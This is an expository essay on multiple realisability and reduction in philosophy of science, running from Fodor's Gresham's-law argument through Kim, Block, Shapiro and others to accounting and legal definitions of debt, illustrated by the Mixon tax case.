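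One might object that only a regular match between types of mental and brain events could be evidence for token physicalism, in which case we may as well accept the stronger claim that the types are identical. Fodor replies by imagining that neuroscientists find a brain event for each psychological event, but that psychological events of the same type are matched with brain events of different types. Suppose that several types of brain event accompany thirst. If neurology could explain why each of them leads people to drink, we would have as much reason to think that every episode of thirst is a brain event as we would if only one type accompanied it.

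### Gresham's law

Gresham's law is that when people are legally obliged to accept two kinds of money at the same face value, but one is worth more as a commodity, they tend to spend the less valuable money and hoard the more valuable.

Todorović and Bregant describe an attempt to exploit this. In the early 1390s, the Duchess of Brabant opened a mint near the territory of her rival, the Count of Flanders, to produce coins that looked much like his but contained slightly less metal. Suppose his coin contained ten grams of silver and hers nine. Most people would accept either, but somebody who could tell them apart would be foolish to spend the heavier coin, because they could melt ten of his and make eleven of hers, with a gram left over.

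Each monetary exchange may be a physical event, as Fodor accepted, but to reduce Gresham's law we would also need a bridge law of this form:

x is a monetary exchange ↔ x is P

Here P must be a kind that physics recognises. A physical description that covered wampum (strings of shell beads used as money in colonial North America), dollar bills and cheques would have to be a *disjunction*, a list of alternatives joined by "or", such as "x is a movement of shell beads, or of printed paper, or of a pen that leaves a certain trail of ink, and so on".

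Even a single item on this list would be difficult to write. A person may move a pen in exactly the same way to sign a petition as to sign a cheque, but only the cheque transfers money. A physical description that distinguished the two would have to include the bank, the account and much of the legal system, without using those words.

Fodor imagines an immortal "econophysicist" who waits until the end of the universe and then lists the physical description of every monetary exchange. If token physicalism is true, such a list must exist. But the econophysicist could compile it only by going through the exchanges one by one, and it would almost certainly not name a kind that appears in any law of physics. It would not be a bridge law either, because a law has to cover exchanges that could have happened as well as those that did. People might have used glass marbles as money, or something nobody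 has invented yet.

Fodor wrote that it would be "an accident on a cosmic scale" if monetary exchanges matched a physical kind. Monetary exchanges have interesting things in common, including the one Gresham's law describes, but these similarities are not physical.

Sticker (2026), in *Projection and Invariance in Scientific Explanation*, argues similarly against treating the law as shorthand for many separate physical regularities. An economist who groups a clipped gold coin with a paper note ignores their physical differences and keeps the shared feature that others must accept them in payment. We can see the pattern of spending and hoarding only after grouping them this way.

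### Could the disjunction be a law?

Perhaps physicists could simply accept long disjunctions. Fodor considers bridge statements of this form, where ∨ means "or":

(4) Sx ↔ P₁x ∨ P₂x ∨ … ∨ Pₙx

Suppose that the starting conditions of Gresham's law have the physical forms P₁, P₂ and so on, and that its outcome has the forms P₁*, P₂* and so on. If the law has no exceptions, then a law of physics must lead from each of the first forms to one of the second. (Fodor draws this as a diagram, his formula 5, with the economic law on top and an arrow for each physical law underneath.) From these laws we can infer:

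(6) P₁x ∨ P₂x ∨ … ∨ Pₙx → P₁*x ∨ P₂*x ∨ … ∨ Pₙ*x

The logic is sound, since "if A then B" and "if C then D" together imply "if A or C, then B or D". So (6) may look like a law of physics, and the disjunctions in it would then seem to be physical kinds after all.

Fodor replies that joining two laws with "or" need not produce a third. It is a law that sunlight causes green plants to make carbohydrate, and another that friction causes heat. But he does not think it is a law that *either sunlight on green plants or friction* causes *either carbohydrate or heat*, even though the statement is true. "Carbohydrate or heat" is not a plausible kind either.

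Evidence for one part of the combined statement does not support the other. If you rub your hands together and they get warm, you have observed a case of the statement but learned nothing about leaves. Philosophers call a predicate *projectible* if observed cases give us reason to expect the same of unobserved ones, and "sunlight on green plants or friction" is not projectible. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim later used jade to argue that Fodor's own higher-level kinds have the same problem, and Fodor replied in 1997.

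Fodor admits that readers need not agree with him about sunlight and friction. But anyone who counts (6) as a law can no longer say that kinds are whatever laws are about, and Fodor does not know what else to say they are. Molina Marchese (2024) argues that disjunctive properties can be genuine natural kinds if they form homeostatic property clusters in Boyd's sense. This might work for some disjunctions. With money, however, it is hard to think of a mechanism that holds beads, banknotes and signatures together other than the practice of accepting them in payment, and a cluster held together by that practice would be an economic kind rather than a physical one.

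Whether multiple realisability rules out reduction also depends on what counts as a reduction. Given (4) for each economic term and enough laws of physics, we could still derive Gresham's law, which is most of what Nagel asked for. *Functionalism as a Species of Reduction* (2020) accepts that multiple realisability gives the special sciences a degree of autonomy, but follows the philosopher Elliott Sober in denying that this is an objection to reduction in a broadly Nagelian sense. Fodor's position is fairly close to this. He proposes a weaker form of the unity of science, in which bridge statements like (4) are true but needn't be laws. He thinks the main point of reduction was always to explain the physical mechanisms by which events conform to higher-level laws, which doesn't require higher-level kinds to match physical ones.

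### Why higher-level laws have exceptions

This weaker picture also helps Fodor with a problem with the original one. If (2a), (2b) and (3) all hold without exception, so does (1), which follows from them. Yet the laws of psychology and economics plainly have exceptions. A defender of the original picture could let the bridge laws have exceptions, but then some economic or mental events might not be physical events. They could instead say that the laws of basic physics have exceptions. That might be true, but it would be odd if the unity of science depended on it.

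On Fodor's account, an exception occurs when something belongs to S₁ in an unusual physical form that no physical law connects to any of the forms of S₂. For example, it is a rough law that thirsty people with a glass of water in front of them will pick it up. But a thirsty person with a glass in front of them may have just got a cramp in their arm. No physical law connects that person's physical condition to any of the movements that would count as picking up the glass. The psychological law fails even though every physical law holds, and a physiologist can explain what happened.

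Fodor thinks that scientists sensibly accept some exceptions to their laws in order to keep general kinds. They could try to remove the exceptions by dividing higher-level kinds wherever the physics differs. Economists would then have separate kinds of money for wampum, dollar bills and cheques. The resulting laws might have no exceptions, but economists could no longer say anything about money in general, which was the reason for having economics.

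Fodor concludes that special sciences exist "because of the way the world is put together", and not just because physics is too difficult to do on a large scale. If quite different neural structures can do the same psychological job, then even a perfect view of every neuron would not give us the kinds that psychologists use. We would still need psychology to know which neural events to group together. This would answer a reductionist who might say that psychologists study minds only because neurons are small and hidden inside the skull.

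### Brains, automata and what Fodor concedes

Fodor expected psychology to resist reduction for the same reasons as economics. He wrote in 1974 that there were no firm data for any but the crudest matches between types of psychological and neurological state. The same psychological function might depend on different structures in different people, or in one person at different times.

Fodor thought it increasingly likely that automata could satisfy the predicates of psychology without satisfying any neurological predicates, since they have no neurons. He credited Putnam with the point that if any such automata are possible, vast numbers of them probably are, because people could build equivalent ones out of practically anything. If so, a bridge law between psychology and neurology is impossible even if every thinking thing so far has had a brain, because a law must also cover the machines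 that could exist.

Oppenheim and Putnam had seen Turing's work on computing machines as a reason for optimism, because it suggested how a network of neurons could think. Their use of it and Fodor's are both legitimate, since a working model of a brain can show that neurons are enough for some mental ability and also that they aren't necessary for it. But Fodor's automata have limited relevance to consciousness, because his argument is about the kinds that occur in psychological laws, and he does not discuss whether an automaton that obeyed those laws would feel anything.

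He also accepts that the question is empirical and that his reasons are not "knock-down". Every kind could turn out to match a physical kind, just as physicists could discover a law about things that someone has moved to within three miles of the Eiffel Tower, but he thinks both very unlikely. So far, he has not been proved wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers now widely acknowledge that reduction is not going to unify science in general in the near future. This could be because reductions are hard to find rather than because there are none.

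### Is Gresham's law a good example?

Todorović and Bregant accept that economists make interesting generalisations about events with very different physical descriptions, but they doubt that Gresham's law is one of these. It worked in medieval Flanders, they argue, because people could melt good coins and recast them as lighter ones. Nobody can do that with shells, paper or plastic, so the law would almost certainly fail for any money not made of metal. All metals share a physical description, in terms of electrons that move freely between atoms. Gresham's law is the standard example of multiple realisation, but on their account it has only one physical realiser.

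*Revisiting Fodor's Argument Against the Unity of Science* argues that either Gresham's law is not multiply realised or kinds in the basic sciences are multiply realised too. Coins can illustrate this. If gold and silver count as one realiser because both are metals, then the law as Todorović and Bregant understand it has a single realiser. If they count as two because they are different elements, then electrical conductivity, an accepted part of physics, also has several realisers, since gold, silver and copper all conduct.

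A defender of Fodor can point out that the kind he was discussing is monetary exchange, with wampum, dollar bills and cheques as examples, and that he did not claim people hoard cheques. He also wrote that readers who disliked Gresham's law could replace it with any true generalisation from a future economics. One candidate is that people usually buy less of something when its price rises. This does not depend on whether money can be melted, and it applies whether people pay with coins, by cheque or by card. To defeat the argument, critics would have to show that generalisations like this one also depend on a single physical kind.

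Gresham's law also probably applies to more than metal. Sticker takes it to cover shells, paper and digital transfers, but gives no historical cases, so this alone won't persuade anyone who agrees with Todorović and Bregant. A better reply comes from colonial Virginia, where tobacco served as money. Planters tended to pay their taxes and debts with their worst leaf and keep the better leaf to sell. They didn't need to melt it, but good tobacco, like good silver, was worth more in some other use than as money.

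Todorović and Bregant are right that this condition excludes many modern forms of money. A pound in one bank account is normally no more useful than a pound in another, so people have no reason to hoard it. Sticker's version of the law is therefore probably too broad. But being "worth more in another use" is an economic condition that both silver and tobacco can meet. The free electrons in silver explain why it conducts electricity, and perhaps why it is easy to melt and shape, but not why anyone would profit from keeping it.

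Todorović and Bregant also complain that Fodor doesn't explain why higher-level laws have exceptions, and that he makes physical detail irrelevant to the higher-level sciences. Neither complaint is quite fair, because he explains exceptions by the varied physical forms of a kind and expects lower-level sciences to account for them case by case. They propose that Gresham's law is an idealised model that holds only under certain background conditions, which other disciplines can identify. This is closer to Fodor's view than they suggest. They also object that he calls economic kinds "natural" without justification, but his argument only needs them to be kinds, natural or not.

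As for the other half of the dilemma, a defender can accept that physical kinds have several realisers, which Fodor never denied. Variety among the realisers is then not enough to prevent a reduction. Gold and copper differ, but physicists can explain why both conduct electricity, because both contain mobile electrons. Fodor's argument depends on monetary exchanges having no such shared physical feature, and none of these critics has suggested one that would cover both a string of wampum and a signature on a cheque.

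## Objections to kinds with many realisers, and the replies

If monetary exchanges have nothing important in common physically, it is fair to ask why they should obey the same economic laws. Jaegwon Kim asked this about pain in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction* (1992). He granted that pain has different realisers in different creatures, but argued that this threatens psychology more than it threatens reduction. Lawrence Shapiro (2000) argued that most supposed cases of multiple realisation are either not genuine or not interesting.

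### Jade and pain

The name "jade" covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Suppose people have examined millions of pieces of jade, all of them green, and then learn from the records that every piece was jadeite. (Real jade can also be white or lavender, but this doesn't affect the argument.) They have excellent evidence that jadeite is green, but none that nephrite is. Kim concludes that "jade is green", which had looked like a well-confirmed law, is really two laws joined together, one of them untested.

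Fodor relied on his readers to agree that a class like "sunlight on green plants or friction" is not a kind. Kim gives a reason, which Block (1996) illustrates with a medical example in *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back*. Suppose 50,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis took ibuprofen and it helped them all. These people also belong to the class of people who have arthritis or lupus, a different disease. If that class were projectible, their records would support the claim that ibuprofen helps everyone with arthritis or lupus. We would then have confirmed that ibuprofen helps everyone with lupus without examining any lupus patients.

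A kind can support generalisations even if we describe its members using "or". Every emerald is either African or non-African, but a jeweller who has seen only African emeralds can expect the others to be green. Kim's explanation is that the two groups of emeralds are alike in the ways that matter, whereas jadeite and nephrite have different structures.

Suppose state H realises pain in humans, R in reptiles and M in Martians. If pain is a role that only these states can fill, a creature is in pain if and only if it is in H or R or M. Fodor denies that such a disjunction is a kind. Kim asks how pain can be a kind when the laws of nature make it equivalent to that disjunction.

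Fodor's position seems to fail whether or not the disjunction is a kind. If it is, he has no objection to reducing pain to it. If it isn't, pain isn't a kind either, and there is no more a general science of pain than there is of jade. Kim prefers the second conclusion. Suppose psychologists establish that sharp pains at random intervals make people anxious. Kim thinks this is true because of how human brains are wired. Martian brains are wired differently, so the human results give us no reason to expect that such pains would make Martians anxious.

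### Causal powers

Kim also has a more direct argument, which uses two principles:

- *Causal individuation*: things belong to the same scientific kind in so far as they have similar causal powers.
- *Causal inheritance*: when a physical state realises a mental state on some occasion, the mental state has exactly the causal powers of that physical state.

Jaegwon Kim defends causal inheritance, the principle that an instance of a mental state has only the causal powers of its physical realiser. He argues that anyone who denies it must accept mental causal powers that nothing physical accounts for. If the principle is true, and the realisers of pain in humans, reptiles and Martians have different causal powers, then human, reptilian and Martian pains belong to three different kinds.

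The step from "different" to "not similar enough" is rather quick. A magnet attracts a steel key but not a brass one, yet either key may turn the same lock. To show that pain is not a kind, Kim must show that H, R and M differ in the powers that matter to psychology, and their physical differences do not establish this.

Aizawa and Gillett, in *Multiple Realization and Methodology in the Neurological and Psychological Sciences*, add that a realiser need not share any powers with what it realises. Their example is a channel in the wall of a neuron that lets potassium ions through quickly and blocks other ions. The channel consists of several proteins that together form a gate and change position when the electric charge nearby changes. No single protein can do what the channel does. A different set of proteins, with different individual powers, might therefore form a gate that did the same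 thing. Kim could reply that the realiser is the whole arrangement of proteins, which does have the channel's powers. That would preserve causal inheritance, but he would still have to show that two different arrangements could not share the power to let potassium through.

### Local reductions

Kim does not think that psychology is a pseudoscience like alchemy. He thinks it can be reduced one species at a time, with bridge laws that apply only within a species:

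If x is human, then (x is in pain ↔ x is in state H)

With enough laws of this form, we could derive human psychology from human neurology. Kim calls this a *local reduction*. Reptiles and Martians would need their own reductions. The states of all three might fall under our concept of pain, because we apply the word by the same criteria in each case, but no single property in nature would correspond to that concept.

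One worry is that human brains also differ from one another and change with age and injury. Kim replies that neuroscientists would not look for the neural basis of human abilities unless they expected people to be reasonably alike. Even if they were wrong, he adds, each person's psychology would still reduce to that person's neurology. This is consistent, but a psychology that applied to only one person, perhaps for only a few years, would lose most of the generality we want from a science.

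The standard example of local reduction is temperature, which Patricia Churchland, Clifford Hooker and others used before Kim's paper. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the temperature of a gas is the mean kinetic energy of its molecules. In a solid, the molecules can only vibrate about fixed positions, so temperature corresponds to a different measure of their motion. A plasma, whose molecules have broken apart, needs a third account. Even a vacuum can have a temperature, that of the radiation passing through it. Physicists nevertheless regard temperature as a textbook case of reduction.

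Temperature therefore counts against Fodor's claim that multiple realisation prevents reduction. But it also counts against Kim's claim that a kind with many realisers falls apart. Heat flows from a hotter thing to a colder one whether they are gases or solids, and a physicist who had tested this only on blocks of iron would be right to expect it of steam. Physicists can also explain why such laws are general. They define temperature T by how much a system's entropy S (roughly, a measure of how many microscopic arrangements are open to it) rises with its energy E, when its volume and composition stay the same:

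1/T = dS/dE

This definition applies to iron, steam and radiation. A reductionist could say that it makes temperature a single physical quantity after all. If so, an abstract relation, rather than a shared material, unites its instances, and functionalists hope to find the same sort of unity in pain.

### Fodor's reply

Fodor answered Kim in *Special Sciences: Still Autonomous after All These Years* (1997). According to Block, one of Fodor's points is that jade is a closed disjunction and pain an open one. Only jadeite and nephrite can be jade, so glass altered to look and behave like jade would not be jade. But something that has never existed, such as a creature with a silicon brain, might be able to feel pain. Block doubts that this helps Fodor, since an open-ended list of realisers seems even less likely to be projectible than a list of two. The difference reflects the fact that jade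 is defined by its composition, which functionalists deny of pain, but it gives us no reason to expect laws about pain.

Fodor's main reply was that such laws plainly exist in other sciences. Mountains are made of all sorts of material, yet geologists make reliable generalisations about them. Whether there are also laws about pain is an empirical question, and noting that pain has many realisers does not settle it. Fodor wrote "I admit that I don't know why" when he asked why there should be stable large-scale patterns at all, given the complicated movements of so many particles.

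Loewer (2009), in *Why Is There Anything Except Physics?*, takes up this admission. If the laws of physics determine how every particle moves, or at least the chances of each movement, they also seem to determine which economic regularities hold. Loewer distinguishes two ways to understand the independence of the higher-level sciences. On the stronger view, their laws are facts over and above the laws of physics. On the weaker view, physics generates all the patterns, but economists and biologists can discover and describe some of them in their own vocabulary without knowing how physics produces them. Loewer thinks Fodor is committed to the stronger view, which Loewer finds implausible. An economist who wants to generalise about debts needs only the weaker view, because the pattern exists on either one.

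### Why different realisers may behave alike

Block offers a partial explanation of what Fodor found mysterious. His *Disney Principle* is that the laws of nature limit the ways of making something that does a given job. The name comes from Walt Disney's films, in which teacups think and talk. In reality, anything that can think needs more structure than a teacup, and Block guesses that nothing made entirely of gas or liquid could think. If only a few designs can do a complicated job, the things that do it will have more in common than the job itself.

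Natural selection, learning and deliberate design also produce similarities. Pens work in various ways, but hardly any dissolve in ink, because such pens would not sell. On their own, these processes tend to produce rather superficial similarities, since selection favours whatever works, however it works. Their effect is greater where the laws of nature leave few options. For example, an eye needs material that lets light through without scrambling it, and few living tissues are transparent enough.

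Some findings should therefore carry over to creatures with different brains, and others should not. The psychologist Roger Shepard studied how readily animals and people treat a new stimulus like a familiar one. Someone who has enjoyed an unfamiliar fruit will probably try another that looks much the same, but is less likely to try one that looks very different. Shepard found that the probability falls off roughly as

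e^(−kd)

where d is how different the two stimuli seem and k is a constant. The curve fits both pigeons looking at colours and people listening to Morse code. Shepard also showed that a good engineer would build this pattern into a creature, given a few simple assumptions about its environment. Block would expect to find it in the next evolved creature we examine, and even in an all-purpose artificial intelligence.

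His contrasting example comes from the Second World War, when US Air Force dentists noticed that pilots in unpressurised planes felt pain connected with old dental work done without a local anaesthetic. The pain occurred because their sinuses expanded at altitude. Natural selection can't have favoured this effect, which is probably a by-product of human wiring, so we have little reason to expect it in a creature that is wired differently.

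Block concludes that being a kind is relative and a matter of degree. Perception, for example, is a good kind for generalisations like Shepard's but a poor one for predicting where an amputee will feel a missing hand. Block answers Kim better than Fodor does because he explains why some generalisations still hold when the realiser changes, though he also concedes that many do not.

Block admits that stories about what evolution favours are easy to make up. A person with a sprained ankle and a bear behind them would do better not to be distracted by pain, even though we might expect pain to distract any creature that feels it, so that it attends to its injury. Block also leaves consciousness out of his reply, because he does not want the reply to depend on his controversial views about conscious states. His argument is about states such as thinking and perceiving, and does not establish that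 creatures with different brains would share any feelings.

### Kinds with a shared history

Millikan agrees with Kim that jade is not a scientific kind. She holds that the members of a scientific kind must be alike for a reason. Samples of a chemical are alike because of their inner structure. Cats are alike because they inherited their genes from the same ancestral stock, though some, such as Manx cats, lack features that most cats have.

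Her most detailed example is a car, the 1969 Plymouth Valiant. Every Valiant came from the same plan, and similar workers and machines built them from the same materials, so generalisations about them are not coincidences, though they have exceptions. Someone who had looked after a few Valiants could predict that another would develop rusty fenders long before the rest of the body gave way, and that its engine would probably not burn oil before 100,000 miles.

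Shared history explains how there can be a science of human psychology even if no two brains are quite alike. But it does not support a psychology of all thinking things. Millikan argues that humans, Martians and independently designed robots would need separate sciences, even if they all had states with the same causal roles. If we define a mental state by a list of causes and effects, everything in that state will fit the list by definition, but we would have no reason to expect any further similarity.

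Block and Millikan therefore disagree about creatures with separate histories. Millikan accepts that selection can produce the same ability by different means, as with the eyes of insects and mammals, but denies that the eyes need be alike in any other way. Block expects the laws of nature to require further similarities. The disagreement is partly factual, because it depends on how many workable designs there are for each ability.

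Some kinds seem to fail in the way Kim predicted. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes an example from Colin Klein (2008), who considered the materials that scientists call brittle. These have a clear marker, since a brittle thing snaps without first bending much. But Klein found that few, if any, of the discoveries about brittle steel carry over to brittle glass. Many steels, for example, become brittle only when cold, whereas window glass is brittle on a warm day too. Some general theory covers both materials, since a long crack weakens either one more than a short crack does, but most of what an engineer wants to know depends on the material. A clear and reliable marker can therefore pick out a class about which there is little to learn.

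### Shapiro's dilemma

Kim took it for granted that pain has several realisers. Shapiro questioned whether we can find interesting examples of this at all. His argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia presents it, is a dilemma about any two things that do the same job:

- If they share most of the properties that enable them to do the job, they are not different realisers.
- If they share few or none of these properties, few or no interesting laws will apply to both.

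Steel and aluminium corkscrews of the same design illustrate the first possibility, and single-lever and double-lever corkscrews illustrate the second. It is hard to think of a generalisation about both designs except that they remove corks, which we already knew when we called them corkscrews. Shapiro calls such laws "numbingly dull".

Eyes are a harder test. A human eye is a *camera eye*, in which one lens focuses an image on the retina. A bee has a *compound eye*, with thousands of small facets that each take in light from a slightly different direction. Shapiro thinks it equally dull to say that both enable an animal to see. But some less obvious generalisations also apply to both. Light spreads out as it passes through a small opening, so the narrower the lens, the less fine detail an eye can resolve. This severely limits the sharpness of a bee's vision, because each facet is tiny. Shapiro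 could fairly object that this is a law of optics, which also applies to telescopes, rather than a law about eyes.

Octopuses also have camera eyes. Putnam had acknowledged their resemblance to ours as evidence against his own view, but other philosophers have cited them as a case of multiple realisation. Mark Couch argued in 2004 that a genuine case requires different realisers with an identical function, and that octopus and primate eyes don't have quite the same function. They differ in their light-sensitive pigments, their retinas and the way they focus, so they respond to different light and at different speeds.

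This standard is demanding. A short-sighted person and a long-sighted one also respond differently to the same light, but nobody concludes that only one of them has vision. Shapiro's dilemma has a similar weakness, because many cases fall between "most" and "few". Two things may share enough properties to obey some interesting laws and still differ enough to count as different realisers.

### Comparing at the same level of detail

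William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argued in 1999 that philosophers had made multiple realisation look common by describing minds and brains at different levels of detail, or *grain*. Suppose we call a person and an octopus hungry because both are looking for food. This coarse description ignores what they want to eat, how they search and when they stop. If we then compare their brains neuron by neuron, we will find one psychological state with two realisers. But we could equally have described their hunger in detail and found two psychological states, or described their brains coarsely and found one type of brain state.

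Bechtel and Mundale also pointed to the success of brain mapping. Neuroscientists have learned much about human vision from macaques, and have used the functions of brain areas to help draw the boundaries between them. This would be surprising if the same visual function had quite different realisers in the two species.

Aizawa and Gillett reply that the success of brain mapping would count against multiple realisation only if multiple realisation made brains irrelevant to psychology. They think it does the opposite, because if certain neurons together produce a psychological ability, what we know about the neurons limits what the ability could be, and vice versa. They cite Brian Keeley's work on electric fish, some of which change the frequency of their signals to avoid jamming one another. Although this behaviour evolved more than once, studies of the fishes' nervous systems have helped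 to explain it.

Aizawa and Gillett also cite evidence of variation within a species. In the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes, cells respond best to lines at particular angles. The arrangement of these cells and the size of the bands of tissue that favour one eye differ from one macaque to another. They admit that nobody can yet connect these differences to a specific psychological ability. Two macaques that differ in these ways might also see in very slightly different ways, in which case this would not be one ability with two realisers.

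The objection about grain is therefore a good warning, but it doesn't show that multiple realisation is an illusion. There is no single correct level of detail. The right level for psychology is the one at which psychologists find useful generalisations. Whether the brain states are alike at a comparable level is still an open question.

### What counts as a genuine case

Polger and Shapiro have proposed criteria that would prevent people from simply choosing the level of detail that suits them. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's account of their 2012 paper, two things are different realisers of one kind only if they meet conditions that amount to the following:

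1. Scientists at the higher level classify them together.
2. Scientists at the lower level classify them differently.
3. The features that lead the lower-level scientists to separate them are among those that lead the higher-level scientists to group them.
4. The lower-level variation between them is greater than the individual differences that the higher-level scientists already recognise.

Polger and Shapiro say that genuine realisers must be "differently the same". Condition 3 excludes a red and a blue corkscrew as different realisers, because colour has nothing to do with pulling corks. Condition 4 excludes cases in which a lower-level difference merely produces a matching higher-level difference. For example, people with normal colour vision have slightly different pigments in the cone cells of their eyes. Polger and Shapiro deny that these pigments are different realisers of normal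 colour vision, because they correspond to slight differences in how people see colours. They reason similarly about ferrets whose brains experimenters had rewired.

These criteria are stricter than common usage but not always easy to apply. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Polger and Shapiro denied in 2012 that camera and compound eyes are a genuine case of multiple realisation, but accepted them as one in their 2016 book. The verdict may depend on whether we compare the eyes' pigments or their optics. The pigments respond to different ranges of light, so the two eyes differ in what they do. The eyes also form images in different ways, and these optical differences help enable each animal to see.

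Mazviita Chirimuuta objects that Polger and Shapiro developed their criteria with corkscrews in mind and paid too little attention to biology. Living systems often keep working when their parts change, which biologists call *robustness*. Condition 4 would probably rule out many of these cases because the system often works slightly less well afterwards, but biologists still want to explain how it keeps working at all.

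### Differences that cancel out

In 2013, Aizawa described a type of case that avoids Shapiro's dilemma. Sometimes several properties together produce a result, and a change in one makes up for a change in another. He called these *compensatory differences*. A simple physical example is the electrical resistance R of a wire, which depends on its length L, its cross-sectional area A and the resistivity ρ of the metal:

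R = ρL/A

Aluminium has about 1.6 times the resistivity of copper, so an aluminium wire has the same resistance as a copper wire of the same length if its cross-section is about 1.6 times as large. The two wires then have exactly the same resistance, and an electrician can use the same formula to calculate the current through either. The choice of metal matters here, unlike in the corkscrew example, because it helps determine the resistance.

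A critic could still count the two metals as one realiser, because both contain mobile electrons. But the example shows that different realisers can produce exactly the same property, and that laws about that property need not be dull.

Carrie Figdor (2010) looked for cases of multiple realisation in the brain, using the concept of *degeneracy*, which in biology means that structurally different things can do the same job. The genetic code is degenerate, for example, because six different triplets of DNA letters specify the amino acid leucine. Neuroscientists have adopted the term because brain scans often show activity in different areas when different people do the same task, and sometimes when one person repeats it.

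Figdor recognises that not all of this variation is multiple realisation. Two people may solve the same problem by different mental steps, and then their psychological states differ as well as their brain activity. She concludes only that multiple realisation in the brain is a viable empirical hypothesis. But if neuroscientists use a concept that allows for several realisers, Bechtel and Mundale can't be right that neuroscientific practice assumes there is only one.

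### Keeping a kind or splitting it

When scientists find that a construct has different realisers, they can keep the construct or divide it. Aizawa and Gillett considered both options in a 2011 paper. Memory is the usual example of division.

In 1953, a surgeon removed parts of both of Henry Molaison's temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus, to treat his severe epilepsy. Afterwards, Molaison, long known to researchers as patient H.M., could hold a conversation and remember much of his early life, but he forgot new events within minutes. The psychologist Brenda Milner asked him to trace the outline of a star while he could see his hand only in a mirror. Like most people, he made fewer mistakes over three days of practice, although each day he did not remember trying the task before.

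Psychologists came to distinguish *declarative memory*, for facts and events, from *procedural memory*, for skills. Some patients with amnesia caused by brain damage could learn new skills but not remember the training. Later studies found roughly the opposite pattern in some patients with Parkinson's disease, which affects a different part of the brain. These patients could remember a training session but had trouble acquiring the habit it was meant to teach.

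Psychologists had behavioural evidence for splitting memory, as well as evidence that it had two realisers. Molaison could no longer remember new events but could still learn skills, and generalisations about remembering events did not carry over to learning skills. This would have been a reason to separate the two abilities even if nobody had known which parts of his brain were missing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Aizawa and Gillett argue that even in this case it is too simple to say that scientists split a kind whenever its realisers differ. Their decision depends on the kind and on what they need it to explain. Vision scientists, for example, know that cone pigments vary and still speak of normal colour vision.

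Closer study of the realisers can also show that they have something in common. A similar chain of chemical signals inside neurons helps turn short-term memories into long-term ones in fruit flies, sea slugs and mice. Researchers have bred mutants that differ in one protein of this chain and can learn but not form lasting memories. John Bickle concluded in 2003 that the formation of long-term memories has a single realiser across very different animals. Aizawa replied that the proteins vary from species to species.

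### Two checks

These disputes suggest two checks for any construct that scientists identify by a marker.

If generalisations carry over from one realiser to another, that is evidence that the construct picks out a kind. Some may carry over and others not, so we have to check the ones we want to use. For example, all clocks gradually drift apart and need resetting, whether they have a pendulum or a quartz crystal. But weaker gravity on a mountain slows a pendulum clock and not a quartz clock.

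Two things count as different realisers of a kind only if they differ in how they produce the feature that marks the kind. A pendulum and a vibrating crystal do, but a brass pendulum and a steel one are the same realiser in different materials.

A construct is a kind with several realisers only if it passes both checks. Brittleness mostly fails the first, though it passes the second, at least if steel and glass break by different mechanisms. Corkscrews of one design made in two metals pass only the first. Electrical resistance suggests that some constructs pass both.

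Both checks assume that we can already tell which things the construct applies to. We can tell that something is a clock by looking at its dial. But to test whether a generalisation about human pain also holds for octopuses, a researcher first needs some reason to think that a particular octopus is in pain, and the available markers of pain come mostly from humans and other mammals.

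## Debt as a kind fixed by rules

Accountants, statisticians and judges regularly have to decide whether something is a debt, and they have published the rules they use, whereas there is no agreed test for pain in an octopus.

### Two official definitions

The International Accounting Standards Board writes accounting rules for companies in many countries. Its *Conceptual Framework*, which guides the Board when it drafts those rules, defines a liability as "a present obligation of the entity to transfer an economic resource" that results from past events. An obligation is a duty that the company has no practical ability to avoid. A contract can create one, and so can the company's customary practices if they leave it no real choice. The resource can be money, goods or services. For the obligation to result from past events, the company must already have received or done something. A firm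 that hires an engineer owes her no salary until she has worked, but after her first week it owes her a week's pay, even if payday is three weeks away.

Debt instruments are financial instruments that require someone to pay principal (the sum borrowed), interest or both in the future. This definition comes from the UN Statistics Division's *Glossary of macroeconomic terms and definitions*, which supports the 2025 edition of the international rules for national accounts. Debt instruments include loans, bonds and bank deposits, since a bank owes its customers the money in their accounts. Some liabilities are not debts. For example, a manufacturer that sells a washing machine with a warranty has an obligation to repair it but hasn't borrowed anything.

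Shares are not debt, because a company need never repay its shareholders. The Banque de France's *Debt ratios of the non-financial sectors* classifies them as liabilities but not as debt. The *Conceptual Framework* classifies ordinary shares as *equity* rather than liabilities. Equity is a claim on whatever remains of a company's assets after subtracting its liabilities. Neither the accountants' definition of a liability nor the statisticians' definition of debt requires any particular material.

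### Loans and shares in court

Whether an investment counts as debt or equity affects how it is taxed. In the United States, a company can deduct the interest it pays from its taxable income, but not the dividends. Shareholders pay tax on dividends but not on the repayment of a loan. This gives the owners of a small company a good reason to call their investment a loan, so judges can't simply accept that label.

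The best-known list of tests is in *Estate of Travis Mixon, Jr. v. United States of America* (1972), a ruling by the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court. In 1960, examiners discovered that an officer of the Bank of Graceville, Florida, had embezzled about $907,000. The bank had insurance, but it needed cash before the insurer would pay. A state regulator threatened to close it unless its directors or shareholders provided $200,000. Travis Mixon, the bank's president, put in $160,000, and two other directors supplied the rest. Nobody set a date for repayment, and the bank paid no interest.

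The bank finished repaying Mixon in January 1963. The government treated the repayment as a dividend, and Mixon paid $126,964.54 in tax, penalties and interest, then sued to get it back. The judges considered thirteen factors:

| Factor | Facts in Mixon's case | How the judges read them |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Name of the document | No note or share certificate, but a written agreement that allowed for later withdrawal | Debt |
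| 2. Fixed repayment date | None, but everyone expected repayment within about three years | Debt |
| 3. Source of repayment | The insurance claim and old loans, not profits | Debt |
| 4. Right to enforce repayment | Only after certain conditions, which were almost sure to be met | Debt |
| 5. Extra say in management | None | Debt |
| 6. Rank among creditors | Unclear | Neither |
| 7. Intent | The directors meant to lend | Debt |
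| 8. Too little capital in the company | The bank had enough | Little weight |
| 9. Advances in proportion to shareholdings | Mixon held 15.3% of the shares but advanced 80% of the money | Strongly debt |
| 10. Source of interest | No interest | Equity, but little weight |
| 11. Ability to borrow elsewhere | Other banks had just lent $300,000 | Debt |
| 12. Use for buying capital assets | None; the money covered daily operations | Debt |
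| 13. Failure to repay when due | The bank repaid once it met the conditions | Debt |

The judges ruled that Mixon had made a loan. They weighed the factors rather than just counting them, because some matter more than others and none is decisive alone. The Ninth Circuit, another appeals court, uses a list of eleven factors and quotes the Supreme Court on the same point.

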